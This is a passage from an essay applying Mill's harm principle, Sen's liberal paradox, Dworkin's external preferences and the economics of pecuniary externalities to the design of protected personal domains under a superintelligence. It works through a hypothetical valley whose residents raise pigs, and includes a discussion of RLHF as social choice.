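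Distress can also make people ill, and illness is harm on almost any definition. Ten imagines Sabbatarians, strict observers of the day of rest, who get so upset about Sunday entertainments that they become physically ill. If their illness could justify a ban, the most easily upset people would have the most power over everyone else. Ten points out that the entertainments contribute to the illness, so it can't be blamed only on the Sabbatarians' unusual sensitivity. Other remedies are more promising than a ban, such as shielding the sufferers from news of the entertainments or helping them bear it calmly. A superintelligence could probably do either for the devout woman if she wanted it to.

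The mother who falls ill with grief over her son's drinking has a stronger claim than a stranger would. Mill says that a man deserves reproach for unkindness if his bad habits grieve his family, and that he may deserve it equally if his harmless habits pain the people he lives with. The mother's claim comes from her tie to her son, so the woman in the distant city has no such claim against the residents. Even the son deserves only disapproval for causing grief, unless he has also broken a more definite duty.

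Jeremy Waldron (1987), in *Mill and the value of moral distress*, goes further than Ten. He argues that Mill must have regarded moral distress as a positive good, because Mill valued moral confrontation and the shattering of complacency as means to social progress. On this view, the woman's sleepless nights may mean the valley has made her reconsider a question she had thought settled, which would count against shielding her from the news. Waldron's claim fits distress caused by a challenging argument better than distress at a rumour about what strangers eat, which may only confirm what she already believed. But he doesn't need every case of distress to do good, because a society that suppressed whatever caused moral distress would prevent the useful kind too.

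### Nuisances that people cannot avoid

The farmer's complaint is different, because the stench reaches him whatever he thinks about pigs. For such cases, Feinberg supplemented the harm principle with an offence principle, which lets the law prevent serious offence to others even when it does them no harm. Ten describes an early version with two tests. The conduct had to be something that would offend almost anyone chosen at random from the nation, and that people could not avoid without unreasonable effort or inconvenience. Feinberg exempted racial and religious insults, which may offend only a minority, from the first test.

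In *Offense to Others* (1985), Feinberg weighed the seriousness of an offence against the importance of the conduct to the person and to society, and considered whether the person could do the same thing elsewhere. He treated an offence as more serious the more intense, lasting and widespread it is, and as less serious if people can easily avoid it or willingly took the risk of meeting it. He also gave less weight to offence that results from abnormal sensitivity.

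Most of the easy cases can be explained by whether people can avoid what offends them. Ten contrasts a couple who have sex on a secluded beach at an odd hour with a couple who do so in a busy shopping centre. Hearing about the couple on the beach may strongly offend many people, but only the shoppers are forced to see the act. Ten argues that, in fairness, people who share streets, shops and workplaces should all have a say in what they see, hear and smell there, but they need no say in what happens beyond their senses. Often people can separate, as when nude bathers and those they offend use different beaches.

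However, it is not enough to consider how avoidable and how serious an offence is. Ten imagines a white majority that is deeply offended when mixed couples kiss in public, but not when white couples do. He thinks no defensible principle of fairness could support banning mixed couples from kissing in public, however deep the offence. So we have to judge what an offence is about as well as how strong it is.

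People's motives for objecting to how others live are often mixed. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981), points out that people who object to pornography on display may partly want pleasant streets and partly condemn the customers, and may be unable to separate the two motives themselves. In such cases he would allow restrictions only if they did no serious damage to the people restricted. The law could make customers travel as far for pornography as they would for diamonds or second-hand books, but it could not forbid plain wrappers in order to embarrass them.

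The offence principle adds to Mill's principle instead of following from it. Mill would allow a ban on public indecency as a violation of good manners, but Ten objects that offence in public is no more a harm, in Mill's sense, than offence in private. Whatever its basis, the offence principle gives the farmer a case for making the residents move their pens away from the road, but not for banning pigs. A superintelligence might let people block out every sight, sound and smell from the valley with almost no effort. Nuisances would then nearly disappear, and most complaints would come from people bothered only by knowing about the pigs.

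### Devlin and Hart on shared morality

Lord Devlin thought that strong public feeling about private conduct could reveal a danger to society. In 1957, a British government committee recommended decriminalising private homosexual acts between consenting men. Devlin replied in a 1959 lecture that a shared morality holds a society together, so society may use the law to defend it, just as it uses the law against treason. If ordinary people felt real intolerance, indignation and disgust towards a practice, he took this as a sign that the practice went beyond what their society could tolerate.

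H. L. A. Hart replied in *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963) that Devlin had no evidence that private departures from accepted sexual morality destroy societies. A society can change its morality and survive. Hart also denied that distress at merely knowing what other people do could be a reason to coerce them. If it were, he argued, people would be free to do only what nobody seriously objected to. A British committee on obscenity and film censorship agreed in 1979. In a passage that Dworkin quotes, it concluded that coercing people because the thought of their acts upsets others would mean denying "any substantive individual liberty at all".

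Devlin also had to explain why a society that may enforce its morality should tolerate different religions. He suggested that believers regard other people's religions as lesser goods rather than evils. Ten replies that this underestimates some religious differences, especially between believers and militant atheists. Devlin's suggestion also has the dangerous implication that we need not tolerate a religion we consider evil.

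Devlin's argument would give outsiders a real complaint if the valley's example were breaking up their society, but that is a claim about harm, and they would need evidence for it. Mill dismissed a similar fear about the Mormons, who had settled in a remote desert after mobs drove them out of their former home. Their polygamy scandalized people thousands of miles away, and one writer proposed a "civilizade" to end it. Mill also disapproved of polygamy, but he thought outsiders should do no more than send missionaries. He argued that a civilization that could succumb to so small a rival must already have decayed.

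### Dworkin's pool and theatre

The shopkeeper who would prefer a world without pork suffers nothing, so a classical utilitarian, who counts only pleasure and pain, can ignore his preference. A preference utilitarian, who tries to satisfy as many preferences as possible and gives more weight to stronger ones, must count it, as must an AI that simply adds up everyone's wishes. The next section explains how even mild preferences like his can bring private choice into conflict with what everyone prefers.

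Dworkin's solution, in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), was to count only personal preferences in political decisions and leave out external ones. A personal preference is about what one does or gets oneself, and an external preference is about what other people do or get. He held that people may still act on at least some external preferences in their own lives. Ten discusses Dworkin's example of a choice between a swimming pool and a theatre. Suppose that of 100 residents, 40 would use a pool, 45 would use a theatre, and 15 would use neither but admire athletes and want them to have a pool. The theatre wins by 45 to 40 if only personal preferences count, but the pool wins by 55 to 45 if the admirers' preferences count too.

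Dworkin called this a form of double counting, because each swimmer benefits from his own preference and again from the preference of someone who wants him to succeed. Hart objected that nobody is counted twice, since the pool's 55 supporters are 55 different people, and that ignoring 15 of them fails to treat them as equals. Dworkin replied that this would be a good objection if preferences were votes, because someone who gives her only vote to the swimmers has no say left if the town discards it. But the admirers have many preferences, and those about their own lives will still count in full when the town decides where to put the library. This reply makes the exclusion look less unfair, but it doesn't show that any preference counts twice, and Dworkin chose not to insist on the term "double counting".

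Dworkin's more important argument is about equality. Utilitarianism is supposed to give everyone's preferences equal weight, so he thinks it contradicts itself if it also counts the preference that some people's count for less. Suppose many people love a woman called Sarah and want her preferences to count double. If the government satisfies this wish like any other, Sarah will get much more than other people, as she would if the law gave her extra weight. In a community with many Nazis, Jews would get less in the same way.

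Utilitarians can reply that they count the Nazis' preference without accepting that the Nazis are right. If the Nazis got their way, it would be because counting everyone's preferences equally had favoured them. This reply removes the contradiction, but counting preferences equally is a poor way to treat people as equals if it can have such a result. Ten similarly thinks that if we should exclude external preferences, the reason is fairness, and that utilitarianism itself doesn't require excluding them.

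Dworkin's rule would exclude the shopkeeper's preference and the devout woman's distress, however many people shared them. But it would still count outsiders' personal preferences, so it would not protect the residents if enough outsiders wanted the valley for holiday homes.

### Malice, envy and altruism

Excluding all external preferences also excludes generous ones. Ten illustrates the problem by changing the example so that the last 15 residents are parents who would mildly prefer a theatre for themselves but care much more about giving their children a pool. If only personal preferences count, the theatre wins by 60 to 40, even though 55 of the 100 residents would rather have the pool. Dworkin could reply that the children's own wishes already count, but it still seems unfair to the parents to record them as supporters of the theatre.

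The economist John Harsanyi proposed a narrower exclusion in 1977. He argued that utilitarians should disregard sadism, envy, resentment and malice, because utilitarianism is based on goodwill towards others and cannot require us to help one person hurt another. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of classical utilitarianism, had held that even the pleasures of malevolence are good in themselves. Ten explains that Stephen drew on this view when he defended punishing gross vice. Mill was closer to Harsanyi, since he classed malice and envy as moral vices rather than faults that concern only the person who has them.

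Harsanyi's rule counts the parents' wish for a pool, but it does much less to protect the valley's residents, because the devout woman may want to ban pork out of love, to save their souls. Many persecutors have thought themselves benevolent. The rule would also let Sarah's admirers secure her an extra share, since they feel only goodwill.

In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000), the legal scholar Howard Chang divides external preferences more finely, separating altruistic and antisocial ones from political and moral ones. The parents want their children to have something the children also want, whereas the devout woman wants to stop the residents from doing what they want. A protected domain needs to exclude only wishes like hers, which would override people's choices about their own lives. Generous people could still spend their own time and money on others, and the athletes' admirers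 could help pay for the pool. Objections to giving galaxies to people whose values one rejects raise the same issue on a larger scale, and a later section considers them.

We can also leave out an external preference without thinking there is anything wrong with it. In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, Hilary Greaves and Harvey Lederman (2016) discuss theories on which satisfying a person's preferences makes her life go better. They say such theories are plausible only if they count just self-regarding preferences. Someone can want to give money to charity even if the gift would not make her own life go better. Similarly, the vet's wish to end the slaughter may be admirable, but she is not a victim of the slaughter.

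The pigs may be harmed, so her objection survives even if we give her wish no weight. On Dworkin's view, as Ten describes it, the harm that cruelty does to children counts, but the majority's belief that cruelty is wrong adds nothing. So we should ask what the pigs feel and whether the harm principle protects them, not how many people the slaughter upsets. If public concern added weight, victims whom nobody liked would get less protection. Mill thought outsiders had to leave the Mormon settlement alone only as long as the women there, whom he considered the possible victims of polygamy, didn't ask for help and anyone dissatisfied was free to leave. Pigs and infants can neither ask for help nor leave, so we need to discuss victims inside a domain separately later.

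### How idealization changes these preferences

The two-part rule relies on idealized preferences outside the protected domain, and idealization would remove some of the outsiders' objections. Ten discusses Wollheim's example of a man who supports penalties for smoking marijuana because he believes that it causes impotence. Similarly, an outsider might feel disgust at the valley's pork because she believes that the pigs spread plague. Once she learned that they didn't, she would have no reason to object. Her idealized preferences would therefore pose no threat to the residents, and a protected domain would matter to them only while she remained mistaken.

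Not all disgust rests on a mistake of this kind. Mill observed that Muslims consider both wine and pork forbidden but find only pork disgusting. Their disgust must have some source besides the belief that pork is forbidden, so it might remain if that belief changed. Religious convictions are harder still, because an AI could not correct them without first deciding whether the religion was true. The result also depends on the method of idealization. Greaves and Lederman note that some theorists require idealized preferences to agree with a person's actual fundamental values, while others allow those values to change. The devout woman would probably still object to pork if her values had to stay the same, but she might stop if they could change. The residents' freedom would then depend on a technical choice by the AI's designers.

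Reflection could also strengthen objections. If the shopkeeper learned more about pigs, his mild preference might turn into the vet's horror. If nearly everyone outside the valley came to agree, extrapolated volition would favour a ban, especially because Yudkowsky discounts a "don't" less than a "do this". Some idealized concerns might involve no victim. After long reflection, outsiders might think it a pity that the residents lead such narrow lives, and want to improve them.

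We therefore cannot protect the valley by assuming that wiser outsiders would be more tolerant. Mill's argument does not depend on the bigot being misinformed. A well-informed wish about what other people eat is still about their lives, and within the protected domain it should carry no more weight than an uninformed one.

Idealized preferences can still be useful evidence. If most outsiders would come to object because of the pigs' pain, that is a good reason to find out how much pain the pigs feel. We could test their motives by asking whether they would still object if the residents ate pork grown from cells, without any animal that could suffer. If they would not, their concern is for the pigs, and the residents may be causing a harm they need to justify. If they would object just as strongly, they are objecting to how the residents live, and the residents should be free to ignore them.

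## Sen's liberal paradox: private choices against unanimous preferences

The economist Amartya Sen proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that once preferences about other people's lives count, a rule for making collective choices cannot always follow unanimous preferences and also guarantee two people one private choice each. So even a wish as mild as the shopkeeper's for a world without pork may not be safe to count along with everyone else's wishes.

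His theorem concerns rules that take everyone's rankings of the possible outcomes and pick an outcome. It sets three conditions:

- **Unrestricted preferences.** The rule has to give an answer however people rank the outcomes.
- **The Pareto principle.** If everyone prefers one outcome to another, the rule never picks the second while the first is available.
- **Minimal liberalism.** At least two people are each decisive over at least one pair of outcomes. If someone is decisive over a pair, the rule never picks the one she likes less while the other is available. Sen had in mind outcomes that differ only in something private, such as the colour of her walls.

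No rule meets all three.

### Prude, Lewd and the book

In Sen's example, two men called Prude and Lewd have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes. Prude would like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let it corrupt Lewd. Lewd would enjoy reading the book, but he would enjoy even more making Prude read it.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
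|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose each man is decisive over whether he himself reads the book.

1. If the choice is between Prude reading it and nobody reading it, only Prude's reading is at stake. He prefers nobody, which rules out Prude reading it.
2. If the choice is between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, only Lewd's reading is at stake. He prefers to read it, which rules out nobody reading it.
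3. Both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so the Pareto principle rules out Lewd reading it.

No outcome is left, because the ranking is circular. Prude reading is better than Lewd reading, which is better than nobody reading, which is better than Prude reading.

The general proof works the same way. Suppose Ann is decisive over outcomes *a* and *b*, and Ben over *c* and *d*. From best to worst, Ann ranks the four outcomes *d*, *a*, *b*, *c*, and Ben ranks them *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*. Ann prefers *a* to *b*, which rules out *b*. Ben prefers *c* to *d*, which rules out *d*. Both prefer *d* to *a* and *b* to *c*, which rules out *a* and *c*. Adding other people doesn't change the result, as long as each shares Ann's or Ben's ranking. If the two pairs have an outcome in common, the proof shortens to the three steps above.

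*A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) points out a flaw in the book example: the men's private spheres are not independent, because at most one of them can read the single copy. But a second copy doesn't remove the conflict. Suppose Prude now ranks the possible readers, from best to worst, as neither, only Prude, only Lewd, both, and Lewd ranks them as both, only Prude, only Lewd, neither. Prude prefers not to read whether or not Lewd does, and Lewd prefers to read whether or not Prude does. If each decides for himself, only Lewd reads, although both would prefer that only Prude did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does what is best for himself and both end up with an outcome they like less than another they could have had.

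The conflict can still arise when people describe the same events differently, as when Prude sees corruption where Lewd sees education. The philosopher Hun Chung extended the theorem to cover such cases, according to the science website Mapping Ignorance.

### Why a small domain doesn't help

An AI that adds up everyone's preferences, giving each person some positive weight, always satisfies the Pareto principle. It therefore cannot guarantee even two of the valley's 10,000 residents the choice of what to read. Protecting each person's choice about only one book would not help. The conflict does not require all eight billion people to prefer the same thing, which will rarely happen. If everyone except Prude and Lewd is indifferent, the sum depends only on those two, and it favours making Prude read.

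The theorem shows only that a conflict can happen. Most people care much more about what they read than about what their neighbours read, and if Prude and Lewd were like that, the AI could respect both men's choices without going against a unanimous preference. A designer who wants a rule that works whatever people prefer still has to decide in advance whether the AI should override private choices or unanimous preferences when they conflict.

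The two-part rule doesn't settle this. The choice between Prude reading and Lewd reading involves both men's private matters, so it falls in neither man's domain alone and, under the rule, idealized preferences decide it. If reflection doesn't change either man's preferences, the AI has to make Prude read instead of Lewd, let Prude refuse, and let Lewd read. These requirements contradict each other even though each man's current and idealized preferences are the same.

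### Leaving out preferences about others

If the AI ignores external preferences, only Prude's wish not to read the book and Lewd's wish to read it remain. Lewd reads it, and the unanimous preference against this outcome disappears because it depended on each man's preference about whether the other reads. Prude alone would even be able to remove the unanimity by withdrawing his preference for reading the book in Lewd's place, since that preference conflicts with what the two men want for themselves.

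*J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity* (2019) helps to explain when such filtering is unnecessary. It compares Mill's principle with unanimity under certain assumptions about how people's preferences relate to their welfare, and suggests that the two are likely to diverge where those assumptions are implausible. It defines a person as nonpaternalistic if his preferences fit with his own interests and with what others prefer. Prude fails this condition because he wants to keep Lewd from the book whatever Lewd prefers.

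Another approach limits the private choices instead of the preferences. In *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025), a condition called Liberalism lets one person's preference decide only between options that leave everyone else's utility unchanged, whatever happens. This condition is compatible with a restricted version of the Pareto principle. But it would define a protected domain poorly if utility includes satisfying preferences about others. Prude's utility falls when Lewd reads, so Lewd's reading would lose its protection just because Prude objects. The designer would still need the filter to remove external preferences before measuring utility.

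One drawback of the filter is that the AI would disregard Prude and Lewd even if both told it, sincerely and with full information, that they would rather Prude read the book. The AI would also have to work out which of their preferences are about themselves, which is hard because people often have mixed motives.

### Rights that people can waive

The philosopher Allan Gibbard kept the Pareto principle and weakened the rights. Karni explains in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics* that Gibbard's rights are alienable, meaning a person can give them up. Prude has a right to have nobody read the book rather than read it himself. But if he insists on this right, Lewd can use his own right to read the book, which Prude likes even less than reading it himself. So Prude has reason to waive his right. Lewd has no such reason, because nobody reading the book is his last choice. Once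 Prude waives his right, he reads the book, and both men prefer this to Lewd reading it.

Gibbard's rule infers the waiver from people's preferences, without requiring anyone to agree to it. An AI that followed the rule could bring Prude the book and tell him that he had waived his right to refuse it. It would be substituting a correct prediction of what he would accept for his permission, which is a small version of the problem a protected domain is supposed to prevent. A designer could require an actual agreement instead.

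It isn't clear that the men would keep such a contract. Once Prude has the only copy, he can leave it unopened, which gives him his first choice. If there are two copies, Lewd also gains by reading his in secret after promising not to. Somebody would therefore have to check what each man reads. A commenter on Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009), a blog discussion of such a contract, thought that the story makes sense as an agreement between friends but becomes dystopian if the two file a formal contract with the state.

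A superintelligence could easily enforce the contract by watching whether Prude's eyes moved down the page. This would make the promise credible, but only by policing what a man reads at home. The contract also makes it unclear which current preferences the domain protects. Lewd has little reason to sign if Prude can change his mind on page ten, but if Prude can't, the AI enforces the wishes he had when he signed against the ones he has now. For matters as personal as reading, a designer could let people make agreements but leave them free to withdraw. People would then be less free in one respect, because they couldn't make the kind of binding promises they make all the time, and some bargains that both sides want would be lost. Paying others to change what they do raises wider questions, which are covered in the section on bargaining.

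### Rights before rankings

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that rights don't belong in a ranking of outcomes. People exercise their rights first, which fixes some features of the world, and society then ranks only the options that remain. Once Prude decides not to read the book and Lewd decides to read it, nothing about the book is left to rank. Both men would still prefer the reverse, but that shared preference no longer determines what anyone should do.

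The economist Kotaro Suzumura describes the conflict as one between a morality that judges outcomes by people's welfare and a claim to liberty that does not depend on welfare. Nozick gives priority to liberty. For an AI, this would mean taking certain decisions out of its control before it optimizes anything. The AI would then sometimes have to let people end up with something that all of them like less than an available alternative.

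Someone also has to settle what the rights are before anyone can exercise them. If there is only one copy of the book, Prude and Lewd cannot both be free to read it, so someone must first decide who gets it. Pattanaik and Xu, in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics* (2006), describe this as an ordinary problem of allocating a scarce good and doubt that it tells us much about people's freedom to run their own lives.

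### A right as a freedom to act

Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992), in *Individual Rights Revisited*, objected that Sen's definition of a right often conflicts with our intuitive view of rights. In their counterexample, which Pattanaik and Xu set out in full, two people each own a white shirt and a blue one and may wear whichever they like. The first person's colour comes first in each pair:

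| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | white, white | blue, blue | white, blue | blue, white |
| Person 2 | white, blue | blue, white | white, white | blue, blue |

Persons 1 and 2 dress at the same time, without knowing each other's preferences. Each avoids the shirt that could lead to his worst outcome, so both wear white. Given that person 1 wore white, person 2 would have preferred to wear blue. If person 2 is decisive over those two outcomes, then on Sen's definition society has violated his right. But he chose his own shirt without interference.

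The same rankings create another problem if each person is decisive over every pair of outcomes that differ only in his own shirt. Person 1's rights then rule out both outcomes in which the shirts differ, and person 2's rule out both in which they match, so no outcome is left, even without the Pareto principle.

Gaertner and his colleagues instead treat a right as part of a game form, which lists what each person may do and what outcome follows from each combination of actions, without mentioning preferences. Person 2's right is that he may put on either shirt and nobody may stop or punish him. If both people were optimists and each chose the shirt that could lead to his favourite outcome, person 1 would wear white and person 2 blue. The outcome would differ from before even though the preferences and options were the same, and both outcomes respect everyone's rights. An AI therefore could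 not implement this right by calculating the correct outcome from people's preferences, however well it knew them, and would have to let people choose their own shirts.

This account doesn't restore the Pareto principle. With two copies of the book, Prude and Lewd can act within their rights and still reach the outcome they both like less. Deb, Pattanaik and Razzolini (1997), in *Game forms, rights, and the efficiency of social outcomes*, worked out which features of a game form allow such conflicts when people respond strategically to one another.

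Pattanaik and Xu also doubt that a list of permitted actions can capture every right. An employer may dismiss a worker for many reasons, but not for being a Muslim. Whether the dismissal violates the worker's freedom of religion depends on the employer's motive, which a game form leaves out. The same difficulty would arise if the superintelligence cut off the valley's medicine. The residents would see the same shortage whether it did so because supplies had run out or because it wanted them to stop eating pork.

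Even so, this is the best account for a designer of protected domains. It fits Nozick's view that rights come before rankings of outcomes, and the AI can respect a resident's freedom to read without first classifying everyone's motives. The designer could add waivers that people actually agree to. But the AI could not also promise to deliver whatever everyone prefers, and it would need a further rule against penalizing people for how they use their freedom.

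### Training AI on human feedback

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied Sen's theorem to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's outputs and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. He concluded that democratic RLHF cannot respect the private ethical preferences of more than one person giving feedback. He also concluded that developers should build models aligned with particular groups or tasks instead of a single model aligned with everyone.

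Mishra's own example doesn't produce the paradox. Two people rank three outputs about a political party: it is fascist (1), it is not fascist (2), or it is too complicated for either label (3). Person A ranks them 3, 1, 2 and person B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra argues that liberal values favour output 3 over output 1 and output 2 over output 3. For a cycle, both people would also have to prefer output 1 to output 2, but B prefers output 2, so the model can give output 2. The theorem doesn't depend on the example, but it shows only that some combinations of preferences make it impossible to respect everyone's private choices. Mishra's claim that every model trained this way will be misaligned with every user goes further than that.

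What a model tells everyone about a political party is also hardly a private matter. Mishra's better example is a student who doesn't want to encounter language she considers racist when she uses a classroom assistant. A developer could let her set this for her own conversations, which would cause conflict only if other users cared what her assistant said to her. Mishra's narrower models would work similarly, and they would have the same drawback as other protected domains. If members of two groups cared more about each other's models than about their own, both groups might prefer to swap control of them.

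*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys results showing that, with unlimited comparisons and a flexible enough model of people's preferences, a standard form of RLHF ranks outputs as the Borda count does. Under this voting rule, an option earns a point each time a voter ranks it above an alternative. In the book example, Prude reading earns three points, nobody reading earns two and Lewd reading earns one. A system that learned from the two men this way would favour making Prude read, because that outcome is acceptable to both of them, and would ignore that the decision was Prude's.

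Other researchers build protection for individuals into the objective. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) treats several alignment goals, including maximizing total welfare and a version with bounds on harm, as optimization problems over the same set of possibilities. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), on welfare economics after the arrival of human-level AI, draws its account of autonomy rights from the debate that Sen began. A bound on harm resembles Nozick's constraints, since it limits the options before the AI looks for the best one. But it only limits how much a person can lose and doesn't determine who decides. Reading one unwelcome novel might harm Prude very little, so an AI that only had to keep his losses small could still make him read it.

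## Price effects and physical effects on others

When the valley's residents burn wood, the smoke makes people in the next town cough. Economists call this a technological externality, because the smoke acts directly on other people's well-being or production. The residents can also affect the next town by buying up a scarce medicine, so that people there pay more for it and some go without. This is a pecuniary externality, because it reaches others only through prices. Most economists think governments have reason to correct technological externalities but not pecuniary ones.

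If protected domains followed that rule, residents could shop, work and trade without checking whether their purchases hurt anyone. But they would have no grounds to object if outsiders priced them out of something they need.

### Two routes from one person's choice to another's loss

The economist Jacob Viner probably introduced the distinction between price effects and physical effects in 1931, when he was studying firms' costs. When an industry expands, it may bid up the price of its raw materials. Every firm in the industry then pays more, although their machines work as well as before.

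Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986), in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, make the difference precise. In simplified form, they write a household's well-being as

well-being = u(x, z)

where x is the list of goods it consumes and z is everything else that matters to it but that it takes as given, such as the level of pollution. The household chooses x, but what it spends at current prices p cannot exceed its income:

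p · x ≤ income

A neighbour's stove changes z, so the household is worse off even though it can still buy the same goods as before. A new buyer of medicine changes p, so the household can no longer afford all of those goods, though they would do it as much good as ever.

One act can affect others both physically and through the market. Wilkinson (2022), in *Market Harms and Market Benefits*, gives the example of a driver who buys petrol for a joyride. Burning the petrol adds to global warming, and buying it may leave the station with none for the next customer.

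### Why price changes cancel out

Suppose the next town buys 1,000 doses of the medicine a year at $10 each, and the valley's orders push the price up to $11. If the town keeps buying 1,000 doses, it pays the sellers $1,000 more a year. Some townspeople may switch to another remedy. They lose less than a dollar on each dose they give up, because it was worth more than $10 to them but less than $11.

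Greenwald and Stiglitz describe the same two steps in general terms. First, buyers' losses and sellers' gains offset each other because the amount bought equals the amount sold. Second, the losses from buying different things are negligible if the price change is small, because people had already bought each good up to the point where one more unit was worth just its price. The outcome therefore stays efficient, meaning no change could benefit one person without harming another. The philosopher Richard Endörfer notes that economists often credit the proof to Scitovsky's *Two Concepts of External Economies* (1954).

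The harm from smoke does not cancel out in this way. If a stove is worth $30 a winter to a household and costs the town $50 in illness, the town could pay the household $40 to stop using it, and both would gain. No such deal is possible for the medicine, because someone who won't pay $11 for a dose won't offer the resident who bought it enough to give it up. Wilkinson thinks this contrast is probably the main reason economists ignore price effects when they assess policies.

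The argument assumes that buyers and sellers are too small to set prices, that prices reflect real costs, and that people can trade everything they want, including insurance against future events. Efficiency is also a weak standard, since an outcome can be efficient even if some people have almost nothing.

### Why the losing candidate has no claim

In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill says that people who succeed in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination gain from other people's wasted effort and disappointment. He says society gives the losers no right to be spared this, and interferes only if the winners used fraud, treachery or force. His view could rest on efficiency, on rights or on the general benefit of competition.

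Efficiency cannot be the whole explanation, because only one of these examples involves prices. When newcomers enter a crowded trade, everyone in it earns less, and customers gain what the established workers lose. But a candidate who comes eleventh in an examination for ten places loses because others got higher marks. No price has changed, so the argument about buyers and sellers doesn't apply.

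Endörfer (2021), in *Should market harms be an exception to the Harm Principle?*, raises another problem for efficiency. Alice's hobby is breaking legs, and she would pay up to $50 to break Bob's. Bob would pay up to $60 to prevent it, so he gives her $51 to leave him alone. Both prefer this to the broken legs, and the result is efficient, but the state should obviously have protected Bob. A defender of markets can reply that Alice threatens to do something she has no right to do, whereas a competitor only offers customers a better price. This is a good reply, but it relies on rights rather than efficiency.

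Kogelmann and Carroll (2024), in *The Moral Status of Pecuniary Externalities*, defend the view based on rights. They discuss Endörfer's case of Ann, who makes her living selling apples until a company sets up next to her and ruins her by selling cheap pears. They argue that the company has not harmed her under Feinberg's definition of harm as a wrongful setback, because she has no right not to face competition. If she did, everyone would, and her own stall would violate somebody else's right. She also has no right to a successful business, because the state would then have to force people to buy from failing shops or subsidize all of them. They add that if every severe loss counted as harm, Taylor Swift would harm her devoted fans by retiring, and the state would have some reason to make her keep singing.

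They consider whether Ann has a right to a job that she finds reasonably satisfying, and reply that under normal conditions she could find one. The valley's weavers might not find such a job if machines outside the valley could undersell them in every trade. Endörfer also objects that property rights need a justification of their own. If the rules of ownership let Ann starve, we have reason to doubt that they were just.

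The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that people who have agreed to "play the game" of the market and profited from it must accept their losses. But Endörfer points out that villagers who stay beside a polluted river have not consented to the pollution. By the same reasoning, Ann doesn't consent to ruin by staying in her trade. Endörfer adds that a person with no savings could not rationally agree to take part in the market if starvation was likely enough.

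Mill himself defends free trade by appealing to the general benefit. He calls trade "a social act" that falls within society's jurisdiction, and he says the case for free trade rests on different grounds from his principle of liberty. He thinks governments should leave sellers free because competition does most to keep goods cheap and good. In *J.S. Mill and Market Harms*, a reply to Endörfer, Saunders concludes that Mill counted competitive losses as real harms but thought society should usually tolerate them. As evidence, Saunders points out that Mill would even let the law regulate having children, because having more workers lowers wages.

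This reading fits Mill's text better than the view that the losers suffer no harm. But it creates a problem for the valley's residents because it puts trade outside the protected domain. Under the two-part rule, idealized preferences would then decide what they could buy and sell. But Mill objects to laws that aim to keep people from getting a particular commodity, such as a ban on importing opium, because they restrict the buyer's liberty. The residents could therefore claim a protected freedom to buy medicine for themselves, but not a right to buy it at last year's price.

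### Hidden information and missing insurance

Greenwald and Stiglitz showed that price effects do not cancel out when people lack information or cannot insure against every risk, as in practically every real economy. A price change can then alter one of the variables in z.

Suppose employers cannot tell good workers from bad ones and pay everyone the same wage. If the wage falls, the best workers may leave first because they have other options, and the average quality of the remaining workers drops. This drop harms every employer who hires from the pool as directly as smoke would. But no single employer has any reason to prevent it, since each has too little influence on the wage.

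To test for such effects, Greenwald and Stiglitz ask whether a small tax or subsidy would leave the government with money to spare after it had compensated every household. Starting from an economy without taxes, the answer is

gain = extra profits from the change in z − extra spending that households need because of the change in z

If z doesn't change, the gain is zero, however much prices move. If z does change, the gain is almost never zero, so some small tax or subsidy could make everyone better off. In the example, a wage subsidy would help if it brought back more good workers than bad ones.

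Missing insurance causes a related problem. Suppose the price of energy is equally likely to be low or high next year. In a high-price year the valley is desperate, and an extra dollar is worth as much to it as $4 now. The energy sellers are comfortable either way, so a dollar is always worth the same to them. A small tax that encourages people to store energy now would lower the price in a high-price year and might shift $100 from the sellers to the valley. Before anyone knows what the price will be, that shift is worth $200 to the valley (half of $400) and costs the sellers $50 (half of $100). If the valley paid the sellers $100 now in return, both would gain. With full insurance, the two sides would already have made such a trade, and a dollar in a high-price year would be worth the same to both. Without it, price changes move money between people who value it differently, and nobody who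 stores or uses energy takes this into account. Lee and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete*, had also argued that price effects matter when people cannot buy contracts that pay out in particular future circumstances.

*Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier's essay on how AI agents could negotiate for people, cites Greenwald and Stiglitz for the claim that externalities are the norm. Krier suggests that people who block a new building should compensate everyone who loses as a result, and he includes higher rents among the losses. But existing landlords gain part of what tenants lose through higher rents, so a scheme that counted only the losses would charge too much.

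Greenwald and Stiglitz proved that taxes could make everyone better off, but their proof doesn't show that each person who loses from a price change has been wronged. They also set aside the politics of getting such taxes passed. A superintelligence could supply much of the missing information and insurance, which might weaken this reason for counting price effects just when people in the valley needed it.

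### Prices that people cannot survive

Even perfect markets would leave some people unable to afford to live. In 1943, hoarding, panic buying and speculation drove up the price of rice in Bengal, and about three million people died, even though the province had just produced its largest rice crop on record. Wilkinson, who recounts the famine, adds that investors and others bid up staple foods in 2007 and 2008, pushing 40 million people into hunger, although the 2008 wheat harvest was also a record. In both cases, sellers may have gained as many dollars as buyers lost, but a dollar did not matter equally to the two sides. Marginal Revolution's *Pecuniary externalities* (2010) makes the same point with the example of a $500 transfer from a poor Haitian, who dies without the money, to a slightly less poor Mexican.

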